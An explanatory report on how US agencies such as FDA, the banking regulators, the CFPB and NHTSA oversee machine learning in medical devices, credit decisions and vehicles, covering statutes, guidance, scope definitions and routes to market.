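# How US regulators oversee machine learning in medical devices, lending and vehicles

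## The three sets of regulators and their powers

Agencies that regulate particular products and industries do most of the federal oversight of machine learning in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. Three banking agencies oversee banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes and enforces rules on consumer credit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees the safety of cars and trucks. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, Congress wrote the main statutes these agencies rely on, with x-ray machines, loan officers and human drivers in mind. The agencies have since had to apply those statutes to software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, scores a loan application or steers a car.

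### Models, suppliers and deployers

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. A lender's programmer might write a rule to reject applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed half their monthly income. Anyone who reads the code can find that rule, dispute it and change it.

In machine learning, the developer supplies examples, such as the records of several hundred thousand past loans and whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The U.S. Code (2024) similarly defines machine learning as a kind of AI in which a system gets better at its task from data or experience, without anyone having to program each step. The trained model takes in data about a new case and produces a prediction, but it may contain no single line that explains why a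 given applicant was turned down.

Reading a machine learning model's code reveals little about how it will behave, so regulators need evidence from tests on cases that were not in its training data. Even good test results can become outdated, because the data a working model receives may change over time, for instance when a hospital's mix of patients shifts. FDA calls this "data drift" in its glossary of AI terms and notes that it can reduce performance. The model itself may also change. A "locked" model always gives the same output for the same input, while a continually learning model changes its behavior as new data arrive. FDA concedes in *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* that its traditional approach to devices was not designed for adaptive systems.

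The loan model in the example does one job, but a general-purpose model, which regulators also call a foundation model, can do many. Its developer trains it on very large and mostly unlabeled collections of text, images or other data, and other firms then build it into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar case. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, describes how one foundation model could underlie both a tool that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report with a user. The paper warns that these training sets are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them, and that the breadth of such a model can make it hard to define the limits of what a device built on it is for.

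A product built on a general-purpose model usually involves two firms. The model supplier develops the model and licenses it to others. The deployer, meaning the device maker, lender or vehicle maker, uses the model and answers to the sector regulator. FDA observed in 2024 that these are usually different companies, and that suppliers do not generally intend their foundation models to be medical devices. One company can fill both roles, as when a carmaker trains its own driving model. Where the roles are split, the deployer has most of the legal duties, although the supplier has much of the knowledge about how the model was developed.

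### Statutes, regulations and guidance

Congress passes statutes, and only Congress can amend them. A statute often leaves the detail to an agency, which fills it in by regulation. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A regulation binds firms much as a statute does, although a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it. An agency can also issue guidance to explain how it reads the law or what it regards as good practice. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from guidance.

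Credit law shows how much a regulation can change while its statute stays the same. The CFPB's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in November 2025 the bureau proposed to rewrite parts of it. Husch Blackwell's law firm alert *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and on April 22, 2026 published the rule as proposed. The change most relevant to machine learning concerns disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the new rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", the regulation's name for that theory of liability, from July 21, 2026. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programs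 for disadvantaged groups.

The Act's wording has not changed, so the dispute is now over whether it ever allowed disparate-impact claims. For the first time in the regulation's nearly fifty years, the CFPB says it did not. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29, 2026 to challenge the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The center's legal analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, describes another case, in the District of Columbia, that seeks to void the rule.

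Guidance is less binding. The standard example in banking is SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". However, a footnote says that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

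Some official papers carry even less weight than guidance. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. It cites the precedent of AI devices in general, for which FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the key guidance following years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case. As early as 2020, its reviewers began to accept predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out listed changes to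 a device without a new submission. Congress expressly authorized these plans several years later.

Much of the AI policy in these sectors is guidance or something weaker. Agencies can revise guidance far faster than regulations, which helps because the technology moves quickly. But guidance gives regulators little to enforce and can easily be withdrawn. For example, a letter was enough to end SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks checked their models for fifteen years.

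### Medical devices: review before sale

FDA's authority over devices comes from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress extended in 1976 to create the present system of device review. The Act sorts devices into three classes by the controls needed to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a Class I device needs only general controls, while a Class II device also needs special controls, such as performance standards or surveillance after sale. A device falls into Class III if neither set of controls is known to be enough and the device supports life, plays a substantial part in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

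A device's class largely determines whether FDA reviews it before sale. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most Class I devices are exempt from review, most Class II devices need a 510(k) (a showing of substantial equivalence to a device already sold legally), and most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical data. A maker that needs a 510(k) cannot sell the device until it receives FDA's clearance letter.

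FDA judges a device for a stated use. The statute requires it to assess safety and effectiveness for the people the maker says the device is for, under the conditions of use on its label, and to weigh probable health benefit against probable risk. This approach works well enough for a tool that spots lung nodules on CT scans, but poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no label listing its medical uses and no defined group of patients. FDA's answer so far, according to Covington's reading of the 2026 discussion paper, is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and the foundation model inside it does not get a separate evaluation.

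The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. It must register its premises, list its products, run a quality management system that FDA inspectors can check, label the device properly, and report incidents in which the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* ties these controls to the device's safety and effectiveness for its intended use, which is judged from the product's design and its maker's claims. The law is concerned with harm to patients' health. Because it covers effectiveness as well as safety, this includes harm from a device that injures nobody directly but fails to detect a disease.

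The statute also gives FDA some room to accept less evidence before a device is sold and rely more on checks afterwards. When the agency decides how much effectiveness data to require for a premarket approval, it must consider whether controls after sale could reduce the amount. Covington noted that the 2026 paper invites comment on a similar approach for generative AI, with more uncertainty accepted at the point of sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

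### Lending: the bank's safety and the applicant's rights

Two separate bodies of law apply to a bank's credit model, one to protect the bank and the other to protect loan applicants. People often confuse them.

Three banking agencies enforce safety-and-soundness law: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They divide the banks among themselves mainly by type of charter. None of them licenses a credit model before a bank uses it. Instead, their examiners continuously supervise the bank, including its capital, loans and internal controls, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Act empowers the agencies to order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice. The law makes the bank responsible for operating safely and soundly. Its purpose is to prevent financial trouble at banks and the losses that bank failures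 cause to depositors, the insurance fund and the wider financial system.

This work includes model risk management, a bank's practices for building, checking, monitoring and governing the quantitative models it relies on. SR 11-7 was guidance on these practices. The OCC and the Federal Reserve developed it together, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). The letter that introduced it, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), described model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Its examples were all harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and reputational damage. The 2026 text is narrower, referring to "adverse financial consequences".

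Under both versions of the guidance, the bank is also responsible for models it buys. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still treats validation of the product, by the bank's staff or by outsiders, as an important part of managing the risk.

Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults accurately and reduces losses, but in doing so rejects applicants of one ethnic group at twice the rate of everyone else. The model may be a financial success for the bank, but fair lending law, above all the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, determines whether the rejected applicants suffered unlawful discrimination. The two bodies of law overlap, since a discrimination judgment costs a bank money and a violation of law can bring in its supervisor. Even so, a thorough validation under SR 11-7 could leave the fair lending question unanswered.

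The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, religion and age. It most clearly prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Applicants who are refused credit are also entitled to an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons. These duties fall on the creditor, even if it is an online lender that no banking agency supervises. The CFPB writes the regulation and shares enforcement with the banking agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Applicants can also sue.

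How much the CFPB enforces depends partly on its staffing, which has been in doubt. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). GAO, Congress's audit office, returned to the subject on December 1, 2026 with *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report on what its subtitle calls significant changes to the agency's priorities and workforce.

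### Vehicles: the maker certifies, the agency follows up

NHTSA works under the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which aims to prevent crashes and the deaths and injuries they cause. The agency writes binding performance standards called Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Manufacturers of vehicles and vehicle equipment must certify that their own products comply, but they do not need federal approval before sale.

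A standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer check that its vehicle passes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) repeats these conditions in explaining the agency's plans for automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task within set limits. The conditions suit brakes, because stopping distance is easy to measure, but it is much harder to write an objective test for whether software will cope with a child who steps out between parked cars. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems only on March 10, 2026, and many existing standards are decades old and assume a human driver.

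No such standard is in place yet, so oversight happens mainly after sale. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect and provide a free remedy, even if the vehicles meet every standard. NHTSA's role depends on learning about failures, but before 2021 it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news reports, local police or companies that chose to report them. Its Standing General Order now requires named companies to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA, between June 2025 and July 2026 its contacts with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

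A vehicle maker can put new driving software on the road without the wait that a maker of high-risk medical devices faces. As a result, more of the evidence about the software's safety comes from public roads.

The table gives lending two rows, because a bank's credit model falls under both bodies of law.

| Field | Main statute | Who enforces it | Who bears the duty | Harm in view | Main point of control |
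|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA | Device manufacturer | Illness or injury to patients | Review of many devices before sale |
| Lending: bank safety | Federal Deposit Insurance Act and related banking law | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Bank | Losses and failure of the bank | Continuous supervision of the institution |
| Lending: fair treatment | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB, banking agencies, Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department, private suits | Any creditor | Discrimination against applicants | Examinations and enforcement of credit law |
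| Vehicles | Vehicle Safety Act | NHTSA | Manufacturer of vehicles or equipment | Crashes, deaths and injuries | Self-certification, then investigations and recalls |

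## Deciding whether a system is covered

Whether an agency can act on a piece of software depends first on a few defined terms. FDA has authority over a "device", NHTSA over a "motor vehicle" and its "equipment", and the banking agencies wrote their 2026 guidance for a "model". Developers know these definitions well and can design or describe a product so that it falls inside or outside them.

### What makes software a medical device

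The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device by its purpose. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a background paper for an advisory committee, gives the Act's definition as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component or accessory, that is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The definition excludes drugs, which work by chemical action or through metabolism.

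The definition of a device does not depend on the technology. A neural network is a device if it looks for tumors but not if it schedules appointments. FDA takes the same approach to generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy for device makers, quotes the agency's statement in August that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

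FDA applies the definition to each function of a product separately, so one product can be partly a device. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, gives the example of Dexcom, which in 2024 added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature turns the user's readings into personal wellness recommendations. The sensor is a device, but Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA before release.

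This approach also makes it hard to count the generative AI devices on the market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Innolitics counts one, a language-model function from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The counts may differ because UpDoc's product, as Innolitics describes it, holds a conversation with the patient but follows a fixed protocol.

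For each function, a developer must determine whether the intended use is medical, whether Congress has excluded that kind of software, and whether FDA intends to enforce the law against it. Congress created the main exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They cover administrative software, electronic patient records, wellness software and some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA has also announced in guidance that it will not enforce device requirements for certain products, even if they are legally devices, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. This policy gives a developer less protection than a statutory exclusion does.

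### Decision support for clinicians

Under section 520(o)(1)(E), clinical decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
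3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. FDA issued the revision on January 6, 2026, and replaced it on January 29 to correct a leftover phrase about time-critical decisions.

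The ban on images and signals keeps much of today's medical AI under FDA's authority because it covers any software that interprets a scan, an ECG waveform or a genetic sequence. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device. The ban doesn't cover software that works only from a radiologist's written findings, so some language models, which can work entirely from the text in a patient's record, may fall outside FDA's authority.

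The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. The 2022 version of the guidance treated a program as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that FDA has removed this language. FDA now says it will use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, though FDA would regulate this program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

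FDA Law Blog calls the change significant "but also a bit confusing". It is confusing because FDA kept its statement that software fails the criterion on recommendations if it gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. The antibiotic program therefore still seems to be a device under the law, and its maker relies on FDA's stated intention not to enforce. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

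The hardest requirement for machine learning software to meet is that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, what data it used and how well the algorithm performed, along with the patient-specific information relevant to the result. It does not ask for an account of every parameter. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program reads only the medical record, offers a list of options and leaves the clinician plenty of time. FDA still classes it as a device, because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, how the training and test cases differed or which variables drove the recommendation.

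FDA is also more likely to regulate a program as a device if it is meant for urgent decisions. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry cannot check the basis for an alert and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A sepsis alarm is a device for this reason, even if it analyzes only the patient's record.

A general-purpose language model that answers doctors' questions would have difficulty meeting some of these tests. FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks and clinical guidelines, and a developer cannot easily show this for answers that draw on a very large training set. It is easier to show for a tool that retrieves published guidelines and displays the passages it relied on.

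Software that meets all four criteria can still be a device. The exclusion does not apply to software that meets the statutory test for Class III, the highest-risk class. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also issue an order, after notice and comment, to regulate a software function as a device if the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Software for patients

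The decision-support exclusion covers only software that health care professionals use. FDA states in its January guidance that software giving decision-support recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

An app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes is clearly a device. It bases the dose on the user's carbohydrate intake, blood glucose before a meal and expected physical activity. Its purpose is to treat a disease, its user is a patient, and the decision is urgent. FDA lists a nearly identical app among its examples of devices.

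Consumer software falls outside device regulation mainly through the wellness exclusion, which covers software meant to help people live healthily, as long as it has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing, relieving, treating or curing a disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statute excludes such software, while physical products with the same purpose depend on the FDA's enforcement discretion.

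FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) revised the agency's policy on general wellness products on January 6, 2026. A product can qualify if its maker's claims concern only general health, such as fitness, sleep, weight or stress, and mention no disease. If the claims do mention a disease, the product can still qualify if it is well accepted that a healthy lifestyle matters for that disease, but the maker must use the wording "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. In either case, the product must be low risk. It cannot pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology, such as a laser, that could injure someone without specific controls.

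Small differences in wording can decide whether a program is covered. A program that tracks sleep and exercise is a wellness product if its maker says it "may help living well with anxiety", but not if its maker claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

The 2026 revision loosens the rules for wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or similar values with non-invasive sensors. A wristband can now report blood pressure as a wellness product if its maker has validated the numbers and makes no medical claims. It can also prompt the user to see a professional, without naming a disease or calling the reading abnormal. FDA treats the same wristband as a medical product if its maker advertises clinical accuracy or intends it to guide medication. FDA also says that its wellness policy is not evidence that a product is safe or effective.

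This boundary leaves many mental health products outside FDA review. In its 2025 paper, the agency cited estimates of tens of thousands of apps for monitoring or supporting mental health, most of them sold as consumer wellness products that it has not reviewed. It had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. A chatbot is a device if its maker says it treats depression, but the maker could sell much the same chatbot as a companion for managing stress and argue that it is not a device.

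### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after FDA published the two guidance documents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within the chatbot where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. They can then ask how their cholesterol is trending or request a summary of their latest blood tests before an appointment. OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the product supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

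Parts of the product, such as the advice on meals and workouts, clearly fit the wellness exclusion. The exclusion for decision support does not apply, because the users are patients. The product's status therefore depends on whether explaining a person's own test results has a medical purpose, and OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle that.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a student essay published by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that OpenAI's chatbot does have a medical intended use. It notes that FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI can expect people to ask about a persistent cough or a worrying blemish to save the cost of a doctor. The essay argues that if the company builds no barrier against such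 use, the omission is part of the design and reveals what the company really intends.

The point about evidence is sound, but the inference from missing barriers goes too far. People also use search engines to diagnose themselves, and few would call a search engine a medical device. Since 2021, FDA's regulation on intended use has provided that the maker of an authorized device does not intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. The rule does not cover ChatGPT Health, which FDA has not authorized, but it suggests that the agency would want more than predictable user behavior to infer intent.

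The features OpenAI advertises are better evidence. ChatGPT Health interprets a person's test results using that person's records, whereas a search engine returns the same page about cholesterol to everyone. OpenAI also says it worked with physicians on how urgently the model should encourage users to see a clinician. Telling a particular person whether their symptoms can wait is close to what FDA regulates when the maker of a triage program claims that the program does this.

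In practice, FDA has not regulated such chatbots. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said on television in January 2026 that "we're not going to outrun that lion", referring to tools that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google". MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that Makary wanted the agency to promote these products while guarding against major safety concerns. His remark did not change the law, and by August the agency had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. Covington noted that FDA declined to say in the August discussion paper which generative AI functions are devices, which is the threshold question for many developers. After the paper appeared, MedTech Dive still described commercial chatbots as outside FDA's purview.

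The law thus leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT Health is covered, and FDA treats it as unregulated. Other developers of chatbots for patients have approached the agency voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, in March 2026 FDA gave a patient-facing clinical application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up work on promising devices. Companies have a reason to seek FDA's approval if they want to make medical claims, and to avoid the agency if they can sell their products without them.

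### Which models the banking guidance covers

To decide whether SR 26-2 applies, a bank considers its own size, whether the tool is a "model", and whether the tool is generative or agentic AI. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally leave out smaller banks unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk, either because their models are numerous and complex or because they do business beyond traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app and scores every applicant with machine learning would probably be covered. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that sent the guidance to national banks, describes the scope a little more broadly, saying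 that the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to the same limitations.

The Federal Reserve's text defines a "model" as a complex method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. A system that learns from past loans to estimate the chance of default is a model, but a rule that rejects applicants whose debt payments exceed half their income is not. The agencies added the word "complex" after 2011 and set no threshold for it, so a bank has some freedom to decide that a simple scorecard no longer counts as a model.

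In footnote 3, the agencies write that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide it in determining the appropriate governance and controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. They also confirm that the guidance's principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

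The agencies therefore expect a bank that uses a chatbot or an AI agent to choose suitable controls, but do not specify which ones. SR 26-2's principles on validation, for instance, do not formally extend to these tools. The footnote does not define "generative" or "agentic". The OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

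FDA decides whether a product is covered based on its intended use, so a generative model that diagnoses disease is covered like any other diagnostic software. The banking agencies' guidance excludes models based on their technique, whatever the bank uses them for, so it covers a conventional statistical model that helps decide on loans but not a language model that does the same job.

SR 26-2 clearly covers a machine learning model that a bank with $200 billion in assets uses to estimate each personal loan applicant's probability of default. The bank is large, the method is statistical, the output is a number, and lending is a significant part of the bank's business.

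Suppose the same bank has a language model read applicants' pay slips and bank statements and write a memo recommending approval or refusal, which a loan officer usually follows. The language model is generative, so it falls outside SR 26-2, and the bank must decide for itself how to control it. The case is less clear if the language model only extracts each applicant's income and passes the figure to the default model. The guidance still covers the default model, and the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. A careful validator would therefore have to test the extracted figures, so some of the guidance's expectations would apply indirectly to the language model. In both cases, the bank remains subject to ordinary supervision.

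### Lenders that are not banks

The three agencies wrote SR 26-2 for the banks they supervise. An online lender without a bank charter is not covered, whatever its size or model. If a bank makes the loans and the online company only supplies the scoring model, the guidance applies because the bank is responsible for models it obtains from others.

Credit discrimination law has a much wider scope. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to any "creditor", defined as anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or regularly arranges for someone else to do so. The definition has no asset threshold and no exception for any technology. If an online lender with $1 billion in loans uses a language model to decide on applications, SR 26-2 does not apply, because the lender is not a bank and the model is generative. The Act's ban on discrimination and its duty to explain refusals still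 apply.

The $200 billion bank also owes these duties for its language model. Footnote 3 limits only the scope of the model risk guidance, and the banking agencies cannot exempt a lender from a statute by leaving a technology out of guidance.

### Vehicles, equipment and levels of automation

The Vehicle Safety Act covers motor vehicles and motor vehicle equipment. A motor vehicle runs on mechanical power and is built primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways. In a 1999 letter about a bicycle with a 33cc engine, NHTSA remarked that people often asked whether a power-assisted bicycle was a motor vehicle or an ordinary bicycle, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates. Delivery robots that travel mainly on sidewalks raise a similar question.

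Motor vehicle equipment includes every system, part or component of the vehicle as originally made, and replacement parts and accessories. NHTSA applies this definition to software. NHTSA (2016) said its task was to protect the public from unreasonable risks in the design, construction or performance of vehicles and equipment. SEMA, a trade association for makers of specialty car parts, told its members at the time that the agency's enforcement bulletin dealt with autonomous vehicles and other non-traditional products, including software that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

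A system can be covered even if no specific standard exists for it. According to the letters in NHTSA's *Interpretations Search*, nobody may sell a vehicle or equipment that fails an applicable federal standard. If no standard applies to a component, its maker has nothing to certify, but NHTSA can still pursue a safety defect.

For software that drives, the next step is to establish how much of the driving it does. Regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

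| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Need not take over within those conditions |
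| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Need not drive |

The important legal boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the human is still driving, no matter how well the car steers itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, noted in comments on a proposed federal rule for connected vehicles that the term "automated driving system" corresponds to Levels 3, 4 and 5.

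The automation level applies to a feature, not the whole car. The same car may offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in slow highway traffic. The level also depends on the manufacturer's design intent, so two systems that handle the same road equally well could have different levels if only one is designed to need constant supervision. Carmakers therefore have some of the influence over classification that software companies have through intended use.

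### Federal and state control of vehicles

The federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states regulate vehicle use by licensing drivers, registering vehicles, writing traffic laws, setting insurance requirements and deciding most questions of liability after a crash. If a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical to it.

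This division was easy to apply when every driver was a person. An automated driving system is a vehicle component that also does the driver's job, so both federal and state governments can claim authority over it. No federal standard yet sets how well such a system must drive, which leaves states more room to set their own rules. California, for example, requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy automated vehicles, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they can carry paying passengers. If NHTSA adopts performance standards for automated driving, states will have to give up any standards that differ on the same aspects of performance.

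A driverless taxi in San Francisco is clearly covered by both federal and state rules. The car is a motor vehicle, its Level 4 driving software is part of it, and NHTSA can order a recall if the software has a safety defect. The company also needs state permits to operate. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck, California suspended the company's driverless permits, which took the cars off the state's roads. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles under federal law.

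A voice assistant in the dashboard is harder to classify. Suppose a carmaker installs one built on a general-purpose language model. It answers questions, finds restaurants and adjusts the heating, but it cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The SAE levels do not apply because the assistant does none of the driving. For the same reason, the Standing General Order, which covers automated driving and Level 2 systems, does not require a crash to be reported just because the driver was talking to the assistant. No federal standard governs what the assistant tells the driver. NHTSA's 2013 driver distraction guidelines are voluntary and cover tasks that drivers do by eye and hand.

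The assistant is still a component of the car as originally made, and therefore motor vehicle equipment. If a speech recognition error caused it to switch off the headlights at night, or if it distracted drivers badly enough to create an unreasonable risk of crashes, NHTSA could treat the fault as a safety defect and require the carmaker to issue a recall. Features unrelated to driving have led to recalls before. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than half a million cars because a function that played sounds through an outside speaker could drown out the pedestrian warning sound required by federal standards.

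If a car's built-in assistant gave a wrong answer about the driver's medication, that would not be a vehicle safety defect unless it made the car more dangerous. The same assistant on the driver's phone would probably be outside NHTSA's authority, because a general-purpose phone app is neither part of the car nor an accessory made for it. If the carmaker let the built-in assistant change lanes on a spoken command, the assistant would become part of a driving feature, and the carmaker would have to determine that feature's SAE level.

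## Getting a machine learning device to market

Once a maker knows that its software is a medical device, it has to find the right FDA route to market. The route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar device is already on sale, and it largely determines how much evidence the maker must produce.

### The three routes

Most makers use the 510(k) pathway, in which they compare their product with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. FDA considers the two substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and any differences in technology "do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness", as quoted in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. A neural network that measures the heart on ultrasound can therefore reach the market by comparison with an older program that takes the same measurement with hand-written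 rules. FDA usually decides within 90 days, counting only the days it spends on review. The median AI device in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

The De Novo route is for a new type of device that has low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker has to show directly that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and FDA aims to decide in 150 review days. If FDA grants the request, later makers can use the device as their predicate. In 2018 FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. Two years later FDA cleared a competing product, EyeArt, through a 510(k) that compared it with IDx-DR.

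Most Class III devices go through premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide evidence about the device itself instead of relying on a predicate. Few AI devices have taken this route, but PAPNET, usually counted as the first AI device, did. It rechecked Pap smears for missed abnormalities, and the FDA approved it in 1995.

A maker can't simply pick the easiest route to market, but what it claims for its software affects which routes are open. Suppose its model detects signs of stroke on CT scans. If the maker claims only that the software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, it will find several cleared products to use as predicates. If it claims that the same model can rule out a stroke so that no radiologist needs to read the scan, it will probably find none, and will need a De Novo request with much stronger evidence. A maker that is unsure can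 ask FDA for advice before it submits, through what the agency calls a pre-submission.

### What a submission has to show

A submission for a diagnostic model has to show how often the model is right about patients whose data were not used to develop it. In January 2025, FDA issued a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that describes the evidence it recommends, much of which is standard practice in medical statistics.

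The maker first divides its data into three sets. It trains the model on one and tunes it on another, for example to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. It keeps the third, the test set, away from the developers until the model is final. All of a patient's images must go into the same set, because a model trained on a woman's earlier mammogram may recognize her anatomy in the next one. Test cases are better if they come from hospitals that supplied no training data, because models can learn to recognize a hospital's scanner, and if that hospital treats sicker patients, the scanner alone will predict disease.

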